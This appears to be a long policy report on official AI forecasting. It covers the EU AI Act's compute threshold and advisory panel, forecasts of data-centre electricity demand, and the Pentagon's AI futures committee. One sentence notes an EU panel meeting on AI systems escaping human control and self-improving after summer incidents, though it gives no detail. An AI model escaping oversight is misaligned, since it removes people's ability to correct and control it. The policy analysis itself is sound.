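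The technical advice comes partly from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. The JRC ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six of their studies (JRC, 2025), including one on training-compute thresholds. Another, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. It argues that some harms, such as those from bias, grow with the number of users. A compute threshold would miss a model trained with modest compute, even if it had 200 million users.

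The other adviser is the scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. The panel can advise on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, but Article 51 doesn't oblige the Commission to consult it before changing the threshold. A majority of its members can send the AI Office a formal alert about a particular model. A third of them, currently 20 of 60, can ask the AI Office to request information from a developer, but the Office may refuse.

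The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the appointment rules. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts through an open call, and they serve renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or the European Free Trade Association countries in its single market. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as the members' choice for chair.

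During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The European rule on publishing declarations is better than the UN panel's. An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The narrower rule is defensible because a ban on every conflict would have excluded many of the people who know how to test these models, but it leaves the Commission to judge cases such as shareholdings.

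These rules protect the panel from AI companies better than from the Commission. The Commission picks the members, the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Members can start work on their own initiative, but the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. If the AI Office does not want an opinion saying the threshold is wrong, it can decline to request one, and the members would have to prepare it unpaid.

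Some of the advisers have already taken part in the debate. Bengio, who sits on this panel and the two international ones, supported a revision in 2025. Markus Anderljung, another member, gave Kumar and Manning feedback on their forecast. Neither action breaches the conflict rules, which concern interests, not opinions. But because of this involvement, agreement between the panel and the published forecast would be weaker confirmation than it appears.

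### Two years of talk about a revision

Calls to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a quick delegated act to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, arguing that the current threshold covers models less capable than legislators intended. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own firms. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question out of its wider simplification of digital law.

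In February 2026, an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year included a revision. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the list, describes the delegated act as "tentatively scheduled". Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the wider simplification took effect in July and left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

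The Commission does not appear to have adopted a new threshold or opened a public consultation on one by late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists a review of technological developments on the agenda for the 18 November meeting of the member states' AI Board, but mentions no change to the threshold. In October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about AI systems escaping human control and improving themselves. Given that summer's incidents, this was probably a better use of the experts' time than work on the threshold, but the threshold also determines which developers have to report such incidents.

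### Whether to fix the number or keep revising it

The best argument for a fixed number is legal certainty. A developer can calculate the compute for a training run from its chips and schedule, so it knows before it starts whether the duties will apply. If the threshold depended on test scores, the developer would find out only after paying for the run. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the compute thresholds for reducing the question to one dimension and abandoning the technologically neutral approach of the original draft. That description is fair, but the threshold is only a first filter, and a crude filter can be useful if it is easy to apply and the regulator can correct its mistakes.

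The Act allows corrections in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't dangerous. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's account of the Commission's guidelines, the burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission rejects its arguments, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions. A provider would therefore take a considerable risk by ignoring the duties while it argued. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, and it notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

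Those who want regular revisions can reply that the rule's scope changes even if the threshold doesn't. Four models were above the threshold at the end of 2023, and the median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028, a roughly fortyfold increase that no one will have voted for. Case-by-case corrections also take staff time, and the AI Office would have to examine far more of them as the number of models grew.

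Defenders of the fixed number reasonably argue that every revision gives companies and governments another chance to lobby. France and Germany, for example, were concerned about the burden on domestic firms, which has no bearing on how dangerous a model with 10²⁵ FLOP is. A formula would leave less room for such pressure. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with almost no growth. The 90% ranges are wide, at roughly 6 to 35, but a team of 36 could handle most of that range.

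Under a moving threshold, a developer can't tell whether its training run is within a factor of ten of a rival's secret one, so the regulator would have to work out the threshold and publish it. Kumar and Manning give the example of a rule that applies for three months at a time, but that is too short, because a 100-day training run would outlast it. An annual threshold that applied to every run starting that year would restore most of the certainty. To set it, the Commission would need to know how much compute the largest run used, and at present it relies mainly on what providers declare. An open letter from several civil-society groups, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

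A one-off increase to 10²⁶ FLOP would be simpler, but its effect would wear off in about two years. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028, about as many as exceed 10²⁵ at the end of 2026.

The increase would also exempt models more capable than those that prompted the rule. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since the end of 2023, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 would match one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP using 2023 methods. That is more than five times the compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest model at the time. The newer model would match Gemini Ultra even if efficiency had improved by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

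A legislator who was worried in 2023 about what Gemini Ultra could do should therefore oppose the increase, unless experience since then has shown that such models are safe. A legislator who wants a small team to concentrate on the most advanced systems should support it, provided that the Commission has a dependable way to identify dangerous models below the new threshold. The Commission's timetable makes it harder to meet that condition. In February 2026 it tentatively scheduled the revision of the threshold for that year but postponed further work on the qualitative criteria for designating models, which it would need to designate any dangerous model below a higher threshold.

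## Forecasts of data-centre electricity demand

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use probably affect more investment than any other official forecasts about AI, because utilities build power stations and lines to match them. Some cover years that have passed, so their errors are starting to show.

Three of the main producers of these forecasts use different evidence. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which the University of California runs for the US Department of Energy, counts the equipment installed in American data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based body with more than 30 member governments, uses a similar model for the whole world and adds scenarios. ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, starts from developers' requests to connect to the grid.

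Berkeley Lab and the IEA forecast energy over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh), while ERCOT forecasts power at the busiest moment, in gigawatts (GW). A constant demand of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. Data centres rarely draw all the power they have reserved, so converting between the two also requires an assumption about how much of it they use:

reserved capacity (GW) = annual use (TWh) ÷ 8.76 ÷ share of capacity used

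Berkeley Lab assumes a share of 50%. On that basis, its forecast of 649 TWh for 2030 corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections.

| | Berkeley Lab | IEA | ERCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Energy Act of 2020 calls for the report | Energy analysis for member governments | Planning the Texas grid |
| Starting data | Shipments of servers and chips, from market analysts | Industry projections of server shipments | Developers' requests, passed on by utilities |
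| Central figure | 649 TWh in 2030 (United States) | 950 TWh in 2030 (world) | 145 GW peak in 2031 (all Texas demand, 2025 forecast) |
| Range | 521–843 TWh in 2030 | About 700 to over 1,700 TWh in 2035 (2025 edition) | 218 GW before discounts |
| Who answers for it | The named researchers | The executive director | Utility officers for the requests, ERCOT for the total |

### Counting the machines

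Congress asked for an update to Berkeley Lab's 2016 study of data centres' energy use in the Energy Act of 2020. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is that update. The Department of Energy's office for industrial efficiency paid for it, and reviewers from about 50 organisations, representing equipment makers and data-centre owners and users, commented on drafts.

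The researchers estimate how many servers are running and how much power each draws on average, then add storage, networking and cooling. For the servers, the calculation is roughly

annual electricity = servers × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.14 means that cooling and other overheads add 14%. A server's average power depends on how much of the time it works:

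average power = (working power × share of time working) + (idle power × share of time idle)

For example, suppose that an AI server with a rated maximum of 10 kilowatts draws 7 when working and 2 when idle. If it works 20% of the time, it averages 3.0 kilowatts and uses about 30 megawatt-hours a year, including overheads. If it instead draws 3 kilowatts when idle and works 30% of the time, it averages 4.2 kilowatts, which is 40% more with the same chips.

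Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026) extended the projection to 2030 and added a central estimate, which the earlier report had lacked. It also showed how much individual assumptions affect the projection.

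| Change in assumption | Use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 TWh | −11% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips shipped | 664 TWh | +2% |
| Servers answering users' requests work more and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh | +21% |

The biggest difference comes from the assumed average utilisation of AI servers answering users' requests, for which there is little data. Shehabi and colleagues had assumed 40% of capacity. Smith and colleagues cut this to about 20% after industry experts told them that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle otherwise. Some experts also suggested that idle power could reach 50% of the rated maximum, while a hardware architect at a chip company supported the 20% that Smith and colleagues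 already used. They kept 20% for the central estimate and tested 30%. They disclosed these choices, but the forecast, which several states could use to plan power stations, depends partly on a few conversations with experts.

If servers are busier and draw more power when idle, data centres use about a fifth more electricity but need the same number of grid connections, because the equipment hasn't changed. Idle power therefore matters more to a company deciding how much gas to buy than to one deciding the size of a substation.

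Berkeley Lab gets its shipment data from commercial analysts, chiefly the market research firms IDC and Omdia. Few outsiders can check the data without paying for it, and the analysts have to infer much of it from companies' revenue and estimated prices. Between releases, IDC cut some forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while its revenue forecasts rose substantially. These changes are consistent because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips, but the number of chips alone is a poor guide to electricity use. IDC also counts all custom-designed AI chips as American, although Google, for one, runs some of its chips in the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Smith and colleagues found no data to correct this.

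The 521–843 TWh range combines the lowest and highest values of every assumption. The researchers think it unlikely that all the assumptions would reach their extremes together, so the range may be wider than it needs to be for these factors. But it leaves out technological breakthroughs, supply shortages and limits on grid power, any of which could push demand outside the range. Because the range has no probability attached, nobody can check its calibration.

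Smith and colleagues put data-centre electricity use in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the range that Berkeley Lab had published in December 2024. They also lowered their estimates for earlier years. Their reported growth of 14% from 2023 to 2024 implies about 168 TWh for 2023, down from the original 176. Anyone scoring Berkeley Lab's forecast must choose which estimates of past use to apply, and the difference of 8 TWh is about a third of a year's growth at that time.

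No official formally endorses these numbers, and both reports carry a disclaimer that the researchers' views are not necessarily the government's. But the Department of Energy can decide how to present the numbers. Its *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* quotes the energy secretary at the time, Jennifer Granholm, as saying "We can meet this growth with clean energy." The 2024 report also estimated data centres' water use and greenhouse gas emissions. The 2026 update, which the department funded under a different administration, estimates neither. The researchers may simply have had less time, but a funder can also easily influence a forecast by leaving out a question, without changing any numbers.

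### The 1999 dispute and the error that followed

Berkeley Lab's reputation in this field dates from a dispute over how much electricity the internet used. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade. They relied on a report that Mills had written for a group backed by the coal industry. Berkeley Lab researchers led by Jonathan Koomey concluded that Mills had overestimated the internet's use about eightfold, largely because he assumed that ordinary equipment drew far more power than measurements showed.

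The forecast that computers would use about half of American electricity was far too high. According to the studies that Shehabi and colleagues cite, data centres used about 1.5% in 2006 and 1.8% in 2014. Those figures exclude home and office computers, but including them would not bring the total close to half. Koomey later helped write the 2024 report, which uses the same method of counting equipment and measuring its electricity use.

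This episode shows that nobody should extrapolate from a number without checking the power draw of the equipment behind it, and people who think today's forecasts are hype can cite it. But Berkeley Lab later underestimated demand. Its 2016 report projected that data centres' electricity use would stay flat until 2020 if trends continued, and fall if the centres became more efficient. Shehabi and colleagues now estimate that use in 2018, 2019 and 2020 exceeded every scenario in that report, because the researchers had not foreseen the rise of AI servers.

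In 2016, Berkeley Lab estimated that data centres had used about 70 TWh in 2014 and projected that use would stay roughly flat for the rest of the decade. It now estimates that they used 76 TWh in 2018, so the forecast for that year was about 8% too low. But it has also lowered its 2014 estimate to about 60 TWh, having concluded that servers used less power and buildings were more efficient than it had thought. On the revised figures, use grew by 27% in four years. The forecast missed this growth, but its overestimate for 2014 partly offset the error.

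Counting equipment works well when the equipment already exists or is on order. IDC's analysts have order data for only the next six months to two years, and beyond that they are guessing what companies will want to buy. An estimate for 2026 made this way deserves much more trust than one for 2030, even though both come from the same model.

### Checking the IEA's path

The IEA published its first major study of the subject, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025. Spencer and Singh (2025) were the lead authors, Laura Cozzi directed the work, and Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, signed the foreword. Governments see drafts of IEA reports but do not approve them line by line as they do the IPCC's summaries. In one report, for example, the IEA thanked its member governments for reviewing the text.

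Governments also fund most of the agency's budget, so they can put pressure on it. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States, the IEA's largest member, would either reform the agency or leave it. He objected to its long-term forecasts for fossil fuels, and there is no sign that this affected its work on data centres. The threat may still make the agency more careful with its other forecasts.

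*Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the International Energy Agency's 2025 report, projects in its central case that data centres will use 945 TWh worldwide in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. The agency's main input is the industry's near-term projections for server shipments, adjusted for demand and supply constraints. Three alternative cases run to 2035. In Lift-Off, companies adopt AI faster and data centres are easier to build, and use exceeds 1,700 TWh. In High Efficiency, better hardware and software hold use to about 970 TWh. In Headwinds, slow adoption and local bottlenecks cause it to level off at about 700 TWh. The agency gives no probabilities for any of them.

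The central projection implies average growth of

(945 ÷ 415)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 14.7% a year

In April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put use in 2025 at 485 TWh, an increase of 16.9% on 415. Steady growth of 14.7% would have given 476 TWh, so the result was about 2% above that path. The agency describes the growth as in line with its projections, and for a single year that is fair. (In a presentation that June, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, described the growth as "almost 20%", though the chart beside it gave 17%.)

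A forecaster can also make an old forecast look accurate by revising its starting point. The IEA does not appear to have revised its estimate for 2024. It reports growth of 17% to 485 TWh, which implies a current 2024 figure of about 415 TWh, or between roughly 410 and 420 TWh allowing for rounding. If it had raised the estimate to 430 TWh, the growth would have been about 13%.

This test shows that the agency has been consistent, but not that it has been right. Nobody meters all the world's data centres, and the 485 TWh is the IEA's own estimate. If the agency's assumptions about how hard servers work are wrong, they will distort both the forecast and this estimate in the same direction. In 2025 the agency acknowledged substantial uncertainty about how much electricity data centres were already using.

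The new central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, only 5 TWh more than before. The first question in the full report, IEA (2026), is whether the agency has adjusted its outlook in light of recent market trends. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a former State Department official who reviewed the 2025 report, it has done so very little. Reaching 950 TWh from 485 TWh in 2025 requires growth of 14.4% a year, so the agency expects growth to slow from 2025's rate of 17%. If growth stayed at 17%, use would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030.

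The IEA forecasts a slowdown even though the largest technology companies expect to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026. According to the IEA, shortages of memory chips, grid connections and electrical equipment limit how much of that money can turn into running servers before 2030. It considers rapid growth in the near term less likely than it did a year ago, but high demand after 2030 more likely, once suppliers have caught up. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that suppliers will take years to respond to very large orders.

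The IEA and Berkeley Lab both model data-centre demand in the United States, but their forecasts for 2030 differ. In its 2025 study, the IEA expected American use to rise by about 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030. That implies about 185 TWh in 2024, close to Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, and about 425 TWh in 2030, well below Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh.

| American data centres | 2024 | 2030 | Average growth |
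|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (2025) | About 185 TWh | About 425 TWh | 15% a year |
| Berkeley Lab (2026) | 192 TWh | 649 TWh | 22–23% a year |

Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments. They had data up to November 2025, while the IEA published in April, so their estimate deserves somewhat more weight. However, the IEA had another year of evidence for its 2026 update and barely changed its global figure. If Berkeley Lab were right about the United States and the IEA's 2025 figures were right about everywhere else, the world would use about 1,170 TWh in 2030, well above the IEA's central projection.

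The disagreement between Berkeley Lab and the IEA should become measurable fairly soon. Berkeley Lab expects American data-centre electricity use to grow by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 302 TWh. If it grew steadily at the IEA's rate, it would reach only about 244 TWh in 2026. The gap of 58 TWh is about 1.4% of all American electricity use, so a mild summer could hide it in national sales figures. Settling the question would require readings from the data centres themselves.

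### Requests for power in Texas

Unlike Berkeley Lab and the IEA, ERCOT is responsible for keeping the Texas grid reliable. If its forecast is too low, Texas may lack the power lines it needs. Electricity users pay for ERCOT's work through a fee, and the state's Public Utility Commission oversees it.

ERCOT's forecast starts with developers' requests to connect to the grid. A developer asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts, and the utility passes the request on to ERCOT. Some developers have signed contracts. For others, an officer of the utility sends a letter stating that the utility expects the project to go ahead. A 2023 Texas law requires planners to consider demand even without a signed contract.

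Connection requests have an advantage over shipment data, which is that they name a place. A national estimate of chip sales can't tell an engineer whether to build a line to Abilene. But requests overstate what developers will build, for reasons that are easy to confuse:

- A developer that wants one campus may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets a connection first. This is double counting, and every request may be sincere.
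- A speculator may request power for land with no customer, hoping to sell the site once it has a connection.
- A developer that does build may ask for more power than it will use, to allow for growth or for equipment that fails.

Each problem reduces the demand that eventually arrives:

expected demand = requests ÷ requests per project × share built × share of capacity used

Planners can't forecast demand from the size of the queue of data-centre power requests alone. When Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026, the queue stood at about 474 GW, whereas demand on the whole Texas grid had peaked at about 85.5 GW in August 2023. If developers file two requests for each project, build half of the projects and use half of the power they reserve, the queue would produce about 59 GW of demand, and Texas would have to expand its grid by more than two-thirds. If they file four requests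 for each project, build a quarter of the projects and still use half of the power, it would produce only about 15 GW, which would be manageable over several years.

Berkeley Lab's estimates suggest that most of the Texas queue is not real demand for this decade. Its central projection implies that American data centres will need about 104 GW of additional connections between 2024 and 2030, and the Texas queue alone is more than four times that. Some of the requests are for later dates, but to use all the capacity requested, developers would have to buy far more chips than analysts expect manufacturers to make.

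ERCOT discounts the requests using its own records. In its 2025 forecast, it delayed start dates by 180 days because projects tend to run late. It counted about half of the power data centres had requested, because existing ones had drawn about half of what they asked for. It also counted only about 55% of the demand backed by an officer's letter. A 1,000 MW campus with such a letter but no contract would therefore have entered the forecast as about 275 MW. These adjustments cut the forecast peak for 2031 from 218 GW to 145 GW.

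Using past projects to correct estimates for new ones is better than taking utilities at their word. Shehabi and colleagues cite research that found utilities have consistently overestimated peak and average demand. Utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have little reason to look hard for duplicate projects. Microsoft, one of the largest builders of data centres, has accused the utility Georgia Power of counting projects that hadn't yet chosen it as their supplier.

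But the past may be a poor guide to the new campuses. The IEA notes that data centres often reserve too much power at first and fill up with servers gradually, so a site that uses half of its connection after one year could use much more after five. Smith and colleagues also report that the industry is working to use more of each connection, so a 50% discount could become too large just as the projects get bigger. The discount for letters could instead become too small, because developers who know that ERCOT will count only half of what they request may request twice as much.

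Texas has tried to improve the requests themselves with a 2025 law that requires the largest users to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, show that they control a site and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. The disclosure rule should catch duplicates within Texas, but not when a developer is also negotiating in another state, such as Ohio. A federal official who added up every grid operator's forecast would therefore still count some campuses twice. The fee will deter speculators with no money, but it is tiny compared with the billions of dollars a large campus costs.

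A larger deposit, refundable when the project opens, would be a better filter because serious developers would lose only the interest. Its drawback is that it would favour the largest technology companies over small developers. But existing customers, who had no say in the developers' plans, pay if ERCOT builds for projects that never arrive.

The August pause will make ERCOT's forecasting record harder to judge. If demand in 2031 falls well short of 145 GW, the forecast may have been too high, or Texas may have kept out projects that would otherwise have used the power. ERCOT could limit this problem by publishing, for each group of requests, how many megawatts had contracts, how many came online, and how much power they used in each following year. Anyone scoring the forecast could then judge the discounts separately from the state's decision to stop approvals.

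### A ministry's figure for Britain

The British government's UK Compute Roadmap, which DSIT published in July 2025, said that Britain would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data-centre capacity by 2030. DSIT also promotes the building of data centres, including through special zones where they get help with planning permission and power.

The word "need" leaves it unclear whether DSIT's figure is a forecast or a target. If Britain had only 3 GW in 2030, the estimate might have been too high, but DSIT could also say that the need was real and policy had failed to meet it. A total of 9 GW would not refute the estimate either, because DSIT said "at least".

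A department in this position has a reason to prefer a high number, which strengthens its case for Treasury money or faster grid connections. That doesn't mean DSIT inflated its 6 GW figure. The department evidently did not take developers' plans at face value. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, mentions 140 proposed data centres that could together require 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. DSIT's figure is only 12% of that, even though it includes data centres that already exist.

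The bigger problem is that the department would also have to admit any error. If private demand turned out to be 3 GW, it would make sense to stop reserving land and grid capacity for the rest of the target. A minister who has promoted the construction would find that hard to announce, whereas an outside forecaster could publish a lower number. DSIT could keep its target and ask another body, such as the grid operator, to publish a separate forecast of what companies will build.

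### A forecaster that needs no approval

American law already separates energy forecasting from energy policy. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is part of the Department of Energy, but under the 1977 law that created the department, the EIA's administrator does not need any other official's approval to collect or analyse data, or to publish the substance of a forecast. The energy secretary therefore has no right to change an EIA forecast before it is published.

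The EIA's own department can't overrule it, but this protection has limits. The president appoints the administrator, with the Senate's consent, and Congress sets the budget. Independence over analysis also doesn't guarantee access to data. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that when the EIA tried a pilot survey of 50 data centres, only 9 replied. The government's general paperwork rules also restrict the EIA. The same report notes that federal agencies generally have to go through a months-long approval process before they can start collecting information on data centres.

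Early in 2024 the EIA used a faster, emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, whose computers also use a lot of electricity, to report their consumption. Miners sued, and the agency abandoned the survey within weeks. Shehabi and colleagues describe an estimate that the agency had already made without the miners' answers. Its analysts identified 137 mining sites, found the power capacity of 101 of them and assumed that they ran at 80% of that capacity, which gave about 70 TWh for 2023.

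The same approach would work less well for AI. Mining machines run almost constantly, so an analyst who knows a site's capacity can make a reasonable guess at its consumption. An AI server's consumption depends on how often people send it requests, which Berkeley Lab had to estimate from conversations with the industry. A compulsory annual survey of electricity use at large data centres would replace that estimate with a measurement, and would give the IEA and Berkeley Lab independent figures to check their forecasts against. Without such a survey, an EIA forecast would not need political approval but would probably rely on much the same commercial shipment data as theirs.

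## The Pentagon's committee on the future of AI

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, has required the US defence department (the Pentagon) to forecast AI since December 2025. Congress gave the task to senior officials who influence budgets and can read classified intelligence, but who would have to judge technologies that their own organisations are buying. This is almost the opposite of the arrangement for energy forecasting, where the EIA has legal independence but struggles to get data on data centres.

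### What the law requires

The full text of the law is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), in an online archive of AI laws. The defence secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The law names 11 other posts: the deputy heads of five armed services and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add representatives from elsewhere in the department.

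Two of the committee's six duties involve forecasts. It must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and assess where America's adversaries are heading with AI. It must also write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, study how AI would affect commanders, develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, and plan defences against hostile use. The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee expires on 31 December 2027.

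*S. 2604* (2025), a bill that U.S. Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July, has nearly the same structure, so comparing the two shows what Congress changed.

| | Senate bill, July 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |
| What to analyse | The "current trajectory" of AI | The "forecasted trajectory" of AI over several future periods |
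| Strategy | Adoption of AGI | Risk-informed adoption, governance and oversight of advanced AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |

The change from "current" to "forecasted" matters because, under the bill's wording, the committee could have met the requirement with a chart of past progress. The new wording is still ambiguous, since the committee could analyse a forecasted trajectory by making its own forecast or by commenting on existing ones. If it relied on existing forecasts, it would probably turn to Epoch and METR, making the Pentagon one more official user of the same few datasets.

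### What the law leaves out

*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that Congress dropped the definition of AGI before passing the law. The committee could therefore call AGI imminent or decades away and be right under some definition. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median dates for two descriptions of full automation were 69 years apart.

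The deleted definition would have helped only a little. It covered systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Two analysts could agree on every test result and still disagree about a system's potential or about which tasks count. The committee can write its own definition, and a measurable one would be better, such as a system that can complete 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month.

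Section 1535 does not require probabilities either. A report describing AGI as "plausible" by 2030 would satisfy the law but would be of little help to Congress in deciding how much to spend on preparing for it.

There is also no requirement for anyone to check the department's past forecasts or score the new ones. The committee itself could not score a forecast for 2030, because it expires more than two years earlier. It could still score some short-range forecasts in the 11 months between its report and its expiry. For example, it could give a 60% chance that a Chinese developer will match a named American model on a named test by October 2027. A dozen such forecasts would be too few to establish whether the committee was well calibrated, but they would show if its view of the pace of progress was badly mistaken.

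The law reserves no seat for an outside expert. The secretary may appoint people from "innovation centers" in the defence sector, and the law defines that sector's networks broadly enough to include companies and universities, so an outsider could perhaps be appointed that way. The committee is free to consult outsiders but is not required to. Congress has its own independent forecaster for the economy, the Congressional Budget Office, but did not create a similar one for AI.

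The department also decides how much of the report the public can read. It has good reason to put intelligence about China in a classified annex, but less reason to classify forecasts of AI's general trajectory, since most of the evidence about that is already public. If those forecasts were classified, only people with security clearances could check later whether they were right.

### No public sign of the committee

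It is unclear whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the department had set it up on time or that it had met. No announcement appears to have followed by late November. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published six days after the deadline, describes the committee's tasks but doesn't mention whether the department had set it up.

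The silence is only weak evidence that the department missed the deadline, because the law doesn't require it to announce either step. Congress could easily have required announcements. The same act requires a separate team, which assesses the department's AI models, to brief the defence committees within 30 days of major milestones.

At least one senator, Jim Banks of Indiana, has requested a staff briefing. He asked for it within 60 days in a March 2026 letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Such briefings are usually private, so the department may have given one without any public record.

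Even if the committee started on schedule, it would have little time for its work. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Four two-hour meetings would give members 80 minutes for each of their six duties. Their staff would have to do the forecasting, but Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget.

The report would also compete with many others for attention. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, who sits on the committee by law as under secretary for research and engineering, has said that AI can draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Drafting routine reports this way is sensible, but much of the value of a forecast comes from arguing about its assumptions, which a committee might never do if it started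 from a finished draft.

### Too few people who know the systems

The best public evidence about the Pentagon's capacity comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and reported in October 2026 on the department's efforts to use AI responsibly. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the GAO found that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was restructuring.

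The division has relevant expertise, although forecasting is not its main job. It leads the department's red teaming of frontier AI, which means attacking advanced models to find their weaknesses, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*. The Pentagon is therefore short of staff in an office where people should be among the best informed about what the newest models can do. The vacancies suggest that the department has given this expertise a low priority, though the committee might still be able to produce a good forecast by drawing on other offices.

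The department's working council on responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division had other priorities. The auditors warned that it could stop meeting again without a charter setting how often it meets. Section 1535 sets how often the steering committee meets, which is one advantage it has over the Senate bill. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the department agreed with the recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing shortage.

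Congress wants the committee to estimate the personnel that AI will require, but the committee can't say how many more AI specialists the department needs without knowing how many it has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify who was in its AI workforce, and so couldn't forecast how many people it would need. GAO's recommendation that someone take charge of identifying this workforce, with a timeline, is still open.

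The department may also fail to collect its own evidence about what AI can do in the field. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the auditors' survey of officials on ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But civilian forecasters can't get records of how systems perform in real operations, and the committee would lose much of its advantage over them if nobody kept such records.

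The separate team that assesses AI models will not fill this gap in time. Basumallik and colleagues report that the team's assessment framework is due in June 2027, four months after the committee's report. The team has until 1 January 2028, the day after the committee expires, to assess the department's major AI systems.

### Powerful members with their own programmes

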